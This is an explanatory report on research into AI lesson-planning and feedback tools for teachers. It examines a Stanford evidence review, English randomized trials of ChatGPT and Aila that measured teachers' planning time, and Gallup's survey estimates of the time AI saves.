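# AI lesson planning and feedback tools: time saved by teachers and effects on student learning

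## The November 2026 review and how it chose its studies

AI lesson planning and feedback tools draft teaching materials, or comments on students' work, for a teacher to check and use. They run on generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content on request. On 13 November 2026 the education news outlet Chalkbeat published an article on research findings about AI in schools, *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026). It reported that the tools can save teachers time and help them give better feedback, but that evidence of students learning more is harder to find.

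Her article rests on the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review that Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, an education research group, had published three days earlier. K-12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18. Seth Walker, Lily Fesler, JP Martinez Claeys, Chris Agnew and Susanna Loeb wrote the review. The hub is a SCALE project that began in January 2025, according to Moon's *Q&A* with Agnew, its managing director. It collects academic papers on AI in education and turns them into guidance for school leaders.

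A teacher who plans with AI types a request, such as one for a fifty-minute photosynthesis lesson for twelve-year-olds that ends with a short quiz, and gets a draft within seconds. Some teachers use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, and others use products made for schools. A feedback tool takes a student's essay or code and the marking criteria, then drafts comments that the teacher can adopt, edit or discard. Planning and feedback tools are both educator-facing, meaning that the user is a teacher, tutor or teaching assistant. With a student-facing tool, such as an AI tutor, the student types the requests.

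How carefully teachers check the drafts depends partly on the software. Researchers who tested several popular teacher assistants found that many made it too easy to send AI material to a class without review, according to the California School Boards Association's post *Research highlights areas of concern with AI teacher assistants*. In *Artificial Intelligence in K–12 Schools*, Barnard, Fesler and Loeb cite a nationally representative 2025 RAND survey in which 53% of American English, math and science teachers reported using AI in instructional tasks, and 54% of middle and high school students reported using it for school.

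### Research terms

A randomized trial assigns people, classes or schools by chance to receive something or not. If a researcher tosses a coin to decide which of several hundred teachers get a tool, enthusiastic and exhausted teachers end up in both groups in about equal numbers, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the tool. A quasi-experiment estimates an effect without random assignment, using a comparison that the researcher chooses, such as schools that bought a tool and similar schools that did not. But a school that buys new software may also have a more energetic principal, and statistical adjustment can only account for differences that somebody measured.

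The comparison group is the participants who did not receive the tool being tested. In some trials, they could still use other AI tools. These trials measure what one tool adds to what teachers already do, which may be much less than the difference between using AI and not using it.

Researchers usually state effects on test scores in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out a group's scores are, so that they can compare results from tests with different scales. Suppose a comparison group averages 60 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, so that about two thirds of the students score between 50 and 70. If students whose teachers have an AI tool average 61, the effect is one point divided by ten, or 0.1 SD. That effect would move a student from the middle of the group past about four in every hundred classmates.

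That effect is tiny by the older convention of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. But he took those cut-offs from social psychology experiments, mostly on American college students, more than fifty years ago. In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) argued that effects that are small by Cohen's standards are large compared with what most programs achieve in real schools. He looked at randomized trials in high-income countries and found a median effect on learning of 0.10 SD. He proposed counting effects below 0.05 SD as small and those above 0.20 SD as large, according to a summary by the Center for Global Development.

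Small effects are hard to detect. Researchers call a difference statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so large, usually less than one time in twenty. By the standard formula, a simple trial needs about 1,570 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. It needs more if it assigns whole classes rather than individual students, and fewer if it can adjust for earlier test scores. A trial with a dozen students in each group can reliably detect only effects larger than 1 SD. A finding of "no significant effect" therefore means that any effect is probably small if the trial was large, but it is almost uninformative if the trial was very small.

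An unaided test is one that students take without access to AI. A student who writes a better essay with a chatbot open may have learned nothing from it, so measuring learning requires a later test without the chatbot. A preprint is a research paper released before peer review, in which other specialists check papers for a journal or conference.

### From 1,686 papers to 52

The review draws on the hub's Research Repository, an online collection. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), an earlier edition of the review from March, describes how papers are selected. A keyword search retrieves papers about AI and education from arXiv, an open archive where researchers post preprints, and staff and outside users suggest others. A language model then scores each paper from 1 to 10 for its relevance to AI in American schools. A researcher confirms or changes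 the score, and papers that score 8 or higher are added. Study quality does not affect selection at this stage. In October 2025, only 8% of the papers in the repository were randomized trials and 5% were quasi-experiments. Most of the rest described how people use AI or reported technical work on the software.

By the end of June 2026 the repository held 1,686 papers. The March edition had already covered 818, and Walker, Fesler and colleagues identified 201 of the 868 new ones as randomized trials or quasi-experiments. They gave 185 of these to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google language model, with instructions based on the What Works Clearinghouse handbook. The Clearinghouse is a body in the US Department of Education that exists to review and summarize the quality of education research (What Works Clearinghouse, *Handbooks & Reviewer Resources*).

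Gemini rated each paper from 1 to 3 on eight points. Some covered how the researchers formed the groups, whether the groups were alike at the start, whether their make-up changed as people joined or left, and whether anything besides the AI tool differed between them. The others covered the outcome, including whether the test measured what it was supposed to and whether the researchers collected scores the same way from everyone. A paper failed if it got a 1 on any point. Of the 185 papers, 81 passed.

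The Stanford researchers added 16 papers that they had come across while preparing the review and had not put through the model, bringing the number for people to read to 97. The readers used a questionnaire based on the same handbook to mark each paper as include, exclude or needs additional review. Two more researchers looked at every paper in the last category. The team accepted 32 of the 97 papers, which, with the 20 from March, brought the total to 52. The review's tables label 48 of these as randomized trials and four as quasi-experiments.

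The machine screening is the most doubtful step. It removed 104 papers before any researcher had judged their methods, and Walker and colleagues acknowledge that it may have thrown out sound studies. In the March round, Fesler and colleagues dropped two of the eight points, the ones on changes in group make-up and on the reliability of the outcome measure, because the model's ratings did not match the papers' actual quality and tended to be too harsh. The November account lists all eight points again without mentioning this exception, and it gives no error rate for the screening. The newer instructions may have fixed the problem. The What Works Clearinghouse is also trying a language model for this job, in a pilot process set out in its *Study Review Protocol* (2025).

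Strict selection matters because reviews without it can reach unreliable conclusions. A meta-analysis combines the results of many earlier studies into one average, and policymakers often treat it as conclusive. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of meta-analyses of AI in education. All 39 favored AI, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed. *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess* (Sawchuk, 2026) similarly reports that recent syntheses favorable to AI were deeply flawed. Walker and colleagues describe the accepted studies in prose instead of calculating an average effect, and they sort the new evidence by whether it supports a March finding, conflicts with it or covers new ground. They count evidence as conflicting only when effects point in opposite directions, so a new study that finds a much smaller benefit than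 an old one does not count as a conflict.

### How little of it concerns teachers

Of the 52 papers, 42 examine student-facing tools and 12 examine educator-facing ones, with two papers counted in both groups. One is a British trial in which human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them, and the other is a Brazilian trial of automated feedback on essays.

The imbalance is growing, as only four of the 32 new papers examine tools for educators. All four are randomized trials and three took place in the United States, but only two involve people who teach school-age children. The other two took place in university courses, each with eleven teaching assistants.

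Even the figure of twelve overstates the amount of evidence on generative AI. The March edition used a wider definition of AI and included some tools that do not generate content, such as programs that analyze recordings of lessons or score essays. Walker and colleagues excluded such tools from their own search but kept the March papers in the total. Three of the twelve educator-facing papers date from 2018 or 2021, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and one of those tested smart glasses that showed teachers which students were struggling.

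Only two of the twelve papers cover lesson preparation, the subject of Chalkbeat's headline. One is a trial in England that measured teachers' planning time, and the other is a trial in Türkiye of a chatbot that teachers could use for planning and many other tasks.

### What the reviewers concluded

Walker and colleagues conclude that AI can reduce the time teachers spend on planning. They also find that educators who receive AI drafts or suggestions give more and better feedback without spending longer on it. AI summaries of student progress led students to start and finish more assignments, though their scores did not rise. The results are mixed for students who use AI themselves. AI seems more likely to help when students use it to understand new material than when they have it produce the work, but neither use improves learning consistently. Students often say they like studying with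 AI but then score no higher than the comparison group. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week report on the review, Schwartz (2026) likewise noted that some uses looked more promising than others and that almost all came with caveats.

The findings on teachers are less settled than this suggests. The reviewers found no new study of planning time between March and November, so their conclusion about planning time still rests on the 2024 English trial. In March, Fesler and colleagues wrote that AI saved teachers time with no evidence of lost quality. The November version adds a warning about unintended effects on students, based on the Turkish trial. Students in that trial lost motivation and confidence when their teachers had the chatbot, though average exam scores did not change.

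Chalkbeat's account differs from the review on this point. Its headline advises teachers not to let the kids know, and its summary says that motivation can suffer when students know their teachers used AI. But nobody told the Turkish students that their teachers were using AI, according to Walker and colleagues. Some may have guessed, but the trial did not test the effect of knowing, and secrecy is not an obvious remedy when motivation fell without any announcement. The review does include one experiment on beliefs about the source of feedback, in which adults received identical AI-written comments labeled as coming from a person or from AI. Those who saw the human label engaged somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

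Three other March conclusions look weaker in the November edition:

- Fesler and colleagues had found that AI support helped less experienced and lower-rated educators most, on the strength of a trial with online tutors. In the Turkish trial the students of lower-performing teachers did worse.
- They had found tutoring chatbots that give hints more promising than general-purpose ones. A new study of American college students had the opposite result: those who received the answer and an explanation at once scored higher than those who got encouragement and hints first.
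- They had reported that students who used general-purpose chatbots did worse on later unaided tests. Two new studies, again of American college students, found that those who used such chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better.

Walker and colleagues suggest that differences in how people used the tools may explain much of this, but add that the studies cannot prove it. Their caution seems right because the studies also differ in country, age group, subject and software, and with so few studies, almost any of these differences could fit the pattern.

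### Limits and funding

Most of the accepted papers are preprints. The review's tables mark 8 of the 52 as peer-reviewed, though the reference list places a few more in journals. Walker and colleagues defend including preprints by arguing that publication is slow and that waiting would exclude important recent work. At least two researchers read each paper behind the key findings. The audit of meta-analyses somewhat supports their argument, since peer review did not catch the faults in those studies. The review's reliance on arXiv is harder to defend. In October 2025, 87% of the repository came from arXiv, where computer scientists post far more than education researchers do, so the search could easily miss a good trial in an education journal. The team tried to fill the gap by asking several language models to name further studies.

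Ten of the 28 new papers on student-facing tools include school students, and the rest involve university students or other adults. Five of the ten come from American schools, compared with none in the March edition. Three of the new papers have fewer than 30 participants. Most of the studies are short, and the reviewers say that nobody yet knows whether any learning gains last.

The search ended on 30 June 2026, so the review omits studies published in the four months before it came out. Several of the trials used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. A newer model might write better lesson plans and more accurate feedback, but it may not reduce the problems that arise when people stop doing the work themselves, and it could make them worse.

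The Walton Family Foundation, the Overdeck Family Foundation and Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, paid for the November review. Google.org is not listed as a funder of the March edition. Google sells AI tools to schools, its model did the first screening, and its researchers ran or helped to run three of the accepted trials, all with favorable results for Google's learning software. Loeb is an author of both the review and the trial with online tutors. The accepted papers include many results unfavorable to AI, so there is little sign that these connections biased the selection, but checking for bias would require looking at the 104 papers that the model rejected.

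## Trials that timed teachers' lesson planning

Walker and colleagues concluded from one trial that AI reduces planning time. The National Foundation for Educational Research (NFER), a British research organization, ran that trial in English secondary schools in 2024 to test ChatGPT. NFER has since completed a second trial, in primary schools, of a lesson-planning tool called Aila. The results came out in October 2026, after the review's search had closed. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that pays for trials of teaching methods in England, funded both trials, and the Hg Foundation co-funded the ChatGPT trial. Teachers with the tool reported spending 31% less time on preparation in the ChatGPT trial and 24% less in the Aila trial.

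### The ChatGPT trial

*ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) reported on a trial with 259 science teachers in 68 schools, all teaching Year 7 or Year 8 (students aged 11 to 13). Thirty-four of the schools, with 129 teachers, were randomly assigned to the ChatGPT group. These teachers received an online guide, developed by the consultancy Bain & Company, on preparing lessons with ChatGPT, and NFER asked them to use the chatbot for ten weeks of the summer term. Teachers in the other 34 schools agreed to prepare their lessons without any generative AI.

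NFER assigned whole schools rather than individual teachers because teachers in one department often plan together. A teacher with ChatGPT might share worksheets and quizzes with a colleague without it, who would then save time too. Roy, Aston and colleagues give this reason in the study plan of the same title. Assigning schools usually makes the results less precise, because teachers in the same school tend to have similar workloads. The loss was probably small here because, according to the plan, differences between schools accounted for only about 2% of the variation in planning time.

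Each week, teachers recorded in an online diary the hours they had spent preparing that week's Year 7 and Year 8 science lessons. They counted evenings and weekends but left out teaching, marking and administration. They reported only hours worked, whereas some surveys have teachers estimate how much time AI saves them. NFER treated the first five weeks as time to learn the tool and based its main result on weeks six to ten.

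Roy and colleagues found that in those weeks a typical teacher without AI spent 81.5 minutes a week preparing these lessons, compared with 56.2 minutes for a typical teacher in the ChatGPT group. The saving was 25.3 minutes, or 31%.

Without a comparison group, a before-and-after comparison of each teacher's time would have made ChatGPT appear to cut planning time by more than half. NFER's *Teacher Choices Trial Summaries* reports that at the start of the trial, teachers spent about two hours a week preparing for five hours of Year 7 and Year 8 science. By weeks six to ten, the teachers without AI were reporting about a third less than that. Some of the fall may come from end-of-year exams, which change teachers' workload in the summer term. Some may also come from a difference in wording, since the opening survey covered preparation done in a particular week, while the diary covered preparation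 for the lessons taught that week.

Neither NFER's key findings nor the EEF's page on the trial, *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, gives a confidence interval, the range of true savings that would fit the data reasonably well. The EEF does call the difference significant, and it rated the security of the finding, meaning how far it can be trusted, as "high". The study plan allows a rough estimate of the range. Roy and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a difference of about two hours over five weeks, and they found a saving of 2.1 hours over that period. If planning times varied as much as they had assumed, the true saving could be from about 6 to 45 minutes a week. The range would be narrower if times varied less.

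Missing diaries are another source of uncertainty. Teachers had to fill in the weeks in order, so gaps could come only at the end of each five-week block. The plan was to fill up to two missing weeks per block with the average of the teacher's other entries. Roy and colleagues allowed for losing about a fifth of the teachers when they calculated what the trial could detect, but the published summaries do not give the number lost. If teachers who found ChatGPT slow also gave up on the diary, the estimated saving would be too large. NFER paid schools £100 per teacher for completing all ten diaries, which should have limited the problem, and the high security rating makes very heavy losses unlikely.

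The schools volunteered. Of the 173 that expressed interest, 76 signed up and 68 qualified. Roy and colleagues expected these teachers to be more favorable toward AI than most, and warned that those told to avoid it might be demoralized. But most were beginners with AI. Poet and Aston write in *Teachers' use of ChatGPT in lesson preparation can save time* that very few of the teachers typically used generative AI to plan lessons before the trial, so most of the comparison group gave up little by avoiding it.

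### The Aila trial

Aila is a free planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a government-funded body that publishes lesson materials for English schools. A teacher picks a year group, subject and topic. Aila proposes a learning objective based on the National Curriculum, then suggests activities, and the teacher refines the plan in Aila or elsewhere. The EEF's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter* describes Aila as a tool for preparing new lessons from scratch. In the earlier trial, teachers mostly used ChatGPT to produce parts for existing lessons.

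The trial ran for ten weeks in the autumn term of 2025 and covered every subject in Years 3 to 6, when children are 7 to 11. Teachers in the Aila group spent an average of two and a half hours a week on preparation, compared with three hours and 19 minutes in the comparison group, a saving the EEF puts at about 49 minutes. This result also has a high security rating, and the summaries again give no confidence interval.

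The EEF's press release gives 464 teachers in 108 schools, but its project page, *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend*, lists 86 schools. The lower figure is probably the recruitment target, left on the page after more schools joined.

According to what NFER told schools when recruiting them, participants filled in a weekly online diary of the hours they spent planning and the sources they used. They also completed surveys before and after the trial and agreed to let NFER see anonymized records of their use of Aila. NFER can use those records to check how often teachers used the tool, but not how long they spent planning, so the 49-minute figure depends on self-reports, as does the 25-minute figure for ChatGPT.

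### Different comparison groups

The two percentages measure different effects. In the ChatGPT trial, the comparison group was supposed to use no generative AI at all, so the 31% is an estimate of the effect of planning with ChatGPT rather than without AI. Roy and colleagues recognized that this condition was already artificial in 2024, when many teachers were experimenting with such tools. They chose it because they thought it would be the most useful comparison while so little evidence existed.

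In the Aila trial, the comparison group could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool except Aila. The 24% therefore estimates the time saved by adding Aila to whatever teachers already use, which is closer to the decision a head teacher now faces. Some of the comparison group may have saved time with other AI tools, so Aila's lower percentage does not show that it saves less time than ChatGPT.

The trials also measured different amounts of work. The ChatGPT diaries covered only Year 7 and Year 8 science, about five hours of teaching a week for the average participant, while the Aila diaries covered all subjects. A secondary teacher who saved time at the same rate across a full timetable would save much more than 25 minutes, but nobody tested this. A physics teacher may have less use for ChatGPT in an exam course she has taught for ten years than in a Year 7 unit on plants.

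One rule in the Aila trial may have increased the measured saving. NFER asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website, which offers ready-made lessons. Schools had to accept this condition to join, according to NFER's *Lesson planning using AI lesson assistant, Aila*. Teachers in the Aila group could still get Oak material through Aila, but any teacher in the comparison group who had relied on the website had to spend time finding or writing something else. If many had relied on it, part of the 49-minute saving is due to this extra work.

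### Quality of the materials

Teachers could save time by preparing worse lessons, so both trials also assessed what they produced. In the ChatGPT trial, NFER asked every teacher to send the materials for three lessons from the last five weeks. A panel of five science teachers judged a sample without knowing which group each lesson came from. They considered clarity, suitability for the class, the quality and accuracy of the science, and how well the activities engaged students and checked their understanding.

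Under the study plan, two panel members would score each lesson separately. The whole panel would then discuss the scores and rank the lessons from best to worst, and an analyst would test whether one group's lessons tended to rank higher. Roy and colleagues found no evidence that quality differed between the groups.

The researchers had planned to rank 40 lessons, but teachers sent in too few. The panel ranked 30, with 15 from each group, according to *History with HAL 9000* by Miller, director of Bradford Research School, which is part of a network that helps schools use research. By a standard formula, a ranking of 30 lessons has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if a lesson from the better group would beat one from the other group nearly four times in five. The ranking could easily have missed a smaller drop in quality, including one that a head teacher would care about. Even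 a ranking of the planned 40 lessons would have detected only a large difference.

Poet and Aston, who both worked on the trial, used the heading "No difference in quality of resources" in their article, but they caution in the text that the sample was limited and that teachers probably sent the materials they were happiest with. That selection would tend to hide a fall in quality if ChatGPT had made teachers' weaker lessons worse without affecting their best ones.

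The panel also judged finished materials, after teachers had checked and changed ChatGPT's output, so its verdict is little evidence of the quality of unedited AI lesson plans, in which other researchers have found faults. Miller reports that when the panel questioned the accuracy of the science in three lessons, the evaluators checked the ChatGPT transcripts and found no errors in them. Of the 69 teachers who answered the final survey, 52% said that the quality of their resources was similar, 26% said it was higher and 22% said it was slightly lower. These 69 were only about half of the teachers assigned to ChatGPT, and the others may have been less keen.

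The EEF says that independent teachers assessed the resources from the Aila trial and that those from the Aila group were "no worse". Strictly, this phrase can refer to the result of a non-inferiority test, in which researchers decide in advance how large a drop in quality would matter, then check whether the data rule out a drop of that size. Suppose they choose five points on a 100-point scale. If the Aila lessons score one point lower, with a confidence interval from four points lower to two points higher, the researchers can say that the lessons are no worse by any margin that matters. If the interval runs from 12 points lower to 10 points higher, the difference is not significant, but the researchers have not ruled out a serious decline.

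The EEF's summary gives neither a margin nor the number of lessons judged, so readers cannot tell which of these situations applies. The result also depends on how many of the judged lessons involved Aila. Teachers used it for only about 7% of their lessons, so if the sample was typical, the assessors were mostly comparing lessons that did not involve Aila.

### Little use and a large saving

That 7% is also hard to reconcile with the time saved. If every lesson takes the same time to plan, a tool used for 7% of lessons can save at most 7% of planning time, but the Aila group spent 24% less time than the comparison group. The ChatGPT result is barely possible under the same assumption. Teachers used ChatGPT for about a third of their lessons and saved 31% of their planning time, so it would have had to remove more than 90% of the planning for those lessons. Yet they mostly used it for one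 or two activities, such as a quiz.

Some lessons take longer to plan than others, since a teacher may reuse last year's slides for one and spend an hour on the next. The table shows how much of the comparison group's planning time the AI-assisted lessons would have to take up, if planned without AI, to produce the savings NFER found.

| | ChatGPT | Aila |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lessons prepared with the tool | about 33% | about 7% |
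| Planning time saved | 31% | 24% |
| Share of all planning those lessons must take, if the tool removes all of it | 31% | 24% |
| Share of all planning those lessons must take, if the tool removes half of it | 62% | 48% |

The bottom row is believable for ChatGPT. It would mean that teachers used the chatbot for lessons that took almost twice as long as average to plan. Many science departments already had slides and worksheets for most lessons, and teachers would have had little reason to use ChatGPT where good materials existed. NFER lists ready-made resources among the main reasons some teachers used it less often.

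The same explanation would have to be more extreme to account for the time saved with Aila. A primary teacher with 25 lessons a week who would normally spend three hours and 19 minutes planning spends about eight minutes on each lesson. She uses Aila for just under two lessons. To save 49 minutes, those lessons must otherwise have taken at least 28 minutes each to plan, even if Aila cut their planning time to zero. If Aila only halves the time, they must have taken 56 minutes each, which leaves about four minutes for each of her other lessons.

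The EEF's findings partly fit this picture. Teachers did not often need to plan a whole lesson from scratch, and they found Aila particularly useful for unfamiliar topics, which presumably take longest to prepare. But many had to adapt Aila's output before using it in class, and teachers tended to use it alongside their usual planning process, so it is unlikely that Aila removed nearly all of the work. Some teachers also preferred other AI tools, so teachers probably did not use Aila for all of the difficult lessons.

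Alternatively, the diaries may exaggerate the saving. Teachers knew which group they were in and what the trial was about, so those asked to use a time-saving tool might have remembered a shorter week, and those told to avoid it a longer one. If Aila really saved 7%, or 14 minutes, the other 35 minutes would have to come from errors like these or from some other difference between the groups. An error of that size is possible when people estimate a week's work from memory. Enthusiasm for Aila seems an unlikely cause, though, since fewer than one in five teachers felt that it had meaningfully changed their teaching or planning.

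The EEF reports that teachers saved more time the more often they used Aila, even when the evaluators left out the first week and the half-term break. Aila may have caused the saving, but the same pattern would appear if keen teachers both used Aila more and reported shorter hours, or if those with the most lessons to write from scratch had the most reason to use it. The 19% of the Aila group who never used it could provide a better check. If they also reported much shorter hours than similar teachers in the comparison group, something other than Aila was affecting the results. The EEF's summary does not give their hours.

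Other AI tools may account for some of the gap. Both groups could use them, so they matter only if one group used them more. A teacher who tried Aila because of the trial, disliked it and switched to ChatGPT would have saved time because she was in the Aila group, but not by using Aila. If the comparison group used other tools more, the gap is harder to explain, because those teachers were saving time as well. In the ChatGPT trial, NFER asked the ChatGPT group to use no other generative AI, so this explanation should not apply there.

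The results could also depend on how the average was calculated. Roy and colleagues planned to analyze the logarithm of planning time if the times were very unevenly spread, and this analysis gives results in the form NFER uses, such as "69% of the time". If NFER did this for both trials, a teacher who went from 20 minutes to 10 counted as much as one who went from six hours to three. One AI-assisted lesson can halve the planning time of a teacher who prepares little else that week, so such teachers could considerably increase the average percentage saved.

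Differences between lessons probably explain most of the ChatGPT result. They may also explain a large part of the Aila result, but that explanation still requires demanding assumptions, so the 49 minutes is best treated as the effect of being in the Aila group. That effect includes any switch to other tools, the comparison group's loss of Oak's website, and any error in the diaries. Chance may also have contributed. A true saving of 10% or 15% would be much easier to reconcile with such light use. A record of the minutes spent on each lesson and whether AI had helped would resolve most of this uncertainty, but the ChatGPT diary recorded only a weekly total of minutes and the number of lessons that involved ChatGPT.

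### Who saved most

In the ChatGPT trial, teachers who were confident with technology saved more time, as did those less confident in their knowledge of science. The Aila trial found a similar pattern, with the largest gains for teachers who were confident with technology, unsure of their subject or teaching methods, or new to the profession. Newer teachers were also more likely to create lesson plans with Aila, according to Tes' *Oak's AI tool cuts planning time but mixed views on effectiveness* (2026). Experienced teachers often preferred to modify plans they already had.

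It makes sense that newer teachers save the most time, since a teacher with ten years of materials has less to gain from a tool that writes new ones. But newer teachers are also the least able to spot a mistake. Poet and Aston similarly note that checking ChatGPT's output may take more work for teachers who are unsure of the science. Some of the reported saving may have come from skipping checks that these teachers ought to make, and neither trial's summary separates that time from the rest.

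Poet and Aston also report that teachers spent less time preparing if they used ChatGPT for more of their lessons and scored well on a quiz about the guide. This comparison is weaker than the main one because teachers were randomly assigned to have ChatGPT, but not to use it often or study the guide. To address this, the study plan uses the random assignment to estimate the effect for teachers who followed the approach, defined as answering at least six of the quiz's eight questions correctly and being in the top 60% of the group for use. The method assumes that ChatGPT saved no time for teachers who didn't meet both criteria. Some of them must have used it and saved a little time, which the calculation would attribute to the teachers who did meet the criteria, so any estimate made this way is probably too high.

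### Falling use

Use of both tools fell during the ten weeks. In the ChatGPT trial, teachers also consulted the guide less often. Roy and colleagues attribute this to the end of the learning phase, but they don't offer the same explanation for the drop in ChatGPT use. Teachers had been told to try ChatGPT as much as they could in the first five weeks, so some decline afterward is unsurprising. The free version at the time, ChatGPT 3.5, could not draw the diagrams that science lessons often need, and teachers rarely asked it to improve a first answer. A trial with current models might find heavier use.

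In the Aila trial, 81% of teachers tried the tool at least once, but few used it regularly. The EEF concludes that teachers who already have resources they like may use a tool only occasionally, even if it is free and matches the curriculum.

Teachers' use of Aila was already falling by the end of their first ten weeks, so it is risky to multiply the weekly savings over a school year. Forty-nine minutes a week for 39 weeks would come to about 32 hours, but only if teachers kept using Aila as much as they did in those ten weeks. By contrast, the ChatGPT saving comes from weeks six to ten, after the initial novelty, and 78% of teachers in that group said they would go on using ChatGPT, typically for only some lessons. NFER planned a follow-up survey of the Aila participants for March 2026.

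### No tests of students

Neither trial tested students. The EEF had originally wanted student attainment to be the main outcome of the ChatGPT trial, but Roy and colleagues give two reasons for dropping it. First, they calculated that 156 schools would be enough to detect an effect of 0.2 SD on a standard science test, but only about a third of the test would cover topics students had studied during the trial. An effect of 0.2 SD on those topics would therefore shrink to about 0.07 SD on the whole test. Because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, detecting an effect that small would take about eight times as many schools, or well over a thousand. Second, they thought ten weeks was too short for a change in planning to affect attainment.

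The researchers expected any benefit to reach students either through better or more varied lessons or through the time teachers saved and could use for something else. The quality panel found no sign of better lessons. Some teachers spent the saved time on other planning, marking or administration, and others worked less. The published result most closely related to students comes from a survey of teachers in the ChatGPT group, in which 35% agreed that ChatGPT had helped them engage their students, 16% disagreed and 49% did neither.

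## Surveys in which teachers estimate the time AI saves

According to a widely quoted estimate, AI saves teachers 5.9 hours a week, or six weeks a school year, which is far more than either trial found. The estimate comes from *Teaching for Tomorrow* (Walton Family Foundation and Gallup, 2025), which reports a survey that the polling company Gallup carried out for the Walton Family Foundation, a funder of the Stanford review. Between 18 March and 11 April 2025, 2,232 American public school teachers answered online. Gallup drew them from a RAND panel that recruits teachers by random sampling, and weighted the answers to match the national teaching force.

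Sixty percent of the teachers had used AI for work that school year, and 32% used it at least once a week. The estimated saving of 5.9 hours is an average for the weekly users only.

### How Gallup arrived at six weeks

Gallup asked teachers to estimate the time saved on individual tasks, not a weekly total. It showed teachers who had used AI a list of nine tasks and asked how often they used AI for each. For every task they did with AI at least monthly, teachers said whether AI saved time, took more time or made no difference. Those who reported a change estimated the hours saved or added per week, to the nearest half hour.

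Gallup subtracted any time that AI added, trimmed the highest and lowest estimates, and added up the results for six of the nine tasks: making worksheets, making assessments, modifying materials for particular students, grading and feedback, analyzing patterns in student learning, and administrative work. It left out the other three to avoid counting the same minutes twice. For example, it left out "preparing to teach", the most common use of AI, because a teacher who makes a worksheet is also preparing to teach. The 5.9 hours therefore covers marking and paperwork as well as much of lesson preparation.

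Gallup multiplied the 5.9 hours saved per week by the 37.4 weeks in an average teacher's contract, which gives about 221 hours a year. It then divided by the 37.5 contracted hours in a week to get 5.9 weeks. But according to the same report, teachers say they work about 50 hours a week, which would make the saving about four and a half weeks.

Some of the estimates look too high. Teachers who used AI only monthly reported saving 2.9 hours a week, or more than 12 hours a month. They may have given their monthly savings when asked for weekly ones. For example, a teacher who saves two hours on one exam a month should answer half an hour a week, but might answer two hours.

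People also tend to leave out the limit to weekly users when they repeat the figure. Fortune (2025) kept it in a news story, but the Walton Family Foundation's *Six Weeks*, a page on the funder's website, attributes the 5.9 hours to "teachers using AI", which would include nearly twice as many people.

### An average for all teachers

In a group of 100 teachers who match the survey, the 32 weekly users would save 5.9 hours a week each, or 189 hours in total, and the 40 non-users would save nothing. If the 28 occasional users also saved nothing, the average for all 100 would be 1.9 hours a week. If all 28 saved the 2.9 hours that monthly users reported, the average would be 2.7 hours, but this is too high because some of them use AI less than once a month.

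Gallup's other figures support the lower end of this range. The Walton Family Foundation and Gallup report that teachers save an average of 2.3 hours a week in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 hours in schools without one. About 19% of teachers work in schools with a policy, so the overall average is about 1.8 hours a week, or just under two contracted weeks a year instead of six.

The report describes the saving in schools with a policy as 26% greater, but 2.3 is 35% more than 1.7. The 26% is the decrease from 2.3 to 1.7. The difference is poor evidence that policies save time, because schools where many teachers already use AI have more reason to write a policy.

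### Newer surveys

The next edition of the study, the Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2026), focuses instead on job demands and expectations. It draws on a survey of 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026. In *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*, Malek Ash and Senseman report that 18% of these teachers had received formal guidance on AI from school administrators and 34% had received no guidance at all. They rely on earlier research for how many teachers use AI.

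Gallup asked educators about time again in the summer of 2026, surveying 1,952 people from its own panel. It did not ask for hours, so the answers cannot be used to update the earlier estimate of 5.9 hours. Brenan (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*, reports that 59% of educators had used AI in the previous school year, and that 64% of those users said it gave them more time for the parts of the job that matter most to them. Utecht (2026), in *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It*, reports that 13% of users said they had "a lot more time", 51% said somewhat more, 29% said AI had no effect and 7% said they lost time. Counting non-users as well, about 38% of educators said they gained time. These answers suggest that most of the gains are modest.

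Teachers' use of AI seems to have leveled off in the United States. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that the EdWeek Research Center found it held steady over the past year. In Britain it is still growing fast. The National Education Union's *State of education*, a 2026 survey of 9,408 members in English state schools, found that 76% used AI for day-to-day work, up from 53% a year earlier. Union members who choose to answer a survey may not be typical, but a separate poll had a similar result. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers in June 2026 and weighted the answers to represent the profession, according to *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (Bett, 2026). Bett, an education technology exhibition, commissioned the poll with the computer maker Lenovo, and both benefit when schools buy technology.

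### Oak's own figures

Oak National Academy, which makes the planning assistant Aila, pays for a yearly evaluation of all its materials. In ImpactEd's *Oak National Academy Evaluation Report (2024-2025)* (2025), 67% of Oak users said Oak had reduced their workload, by a median of four hours a week. Another 4% said it had increased their workload, by a median of five hours.

The four-hour figure covers everything on Oak's website, including ready-made slides, worksheets, quizzes and videos, so it is not an estimate of the time AI saves. ImpactEd's headline finding is a positive effect on workload for 85% of users, but this includes 18% who said their workload had not changed and that they now spent more of their time on work that benefits students.

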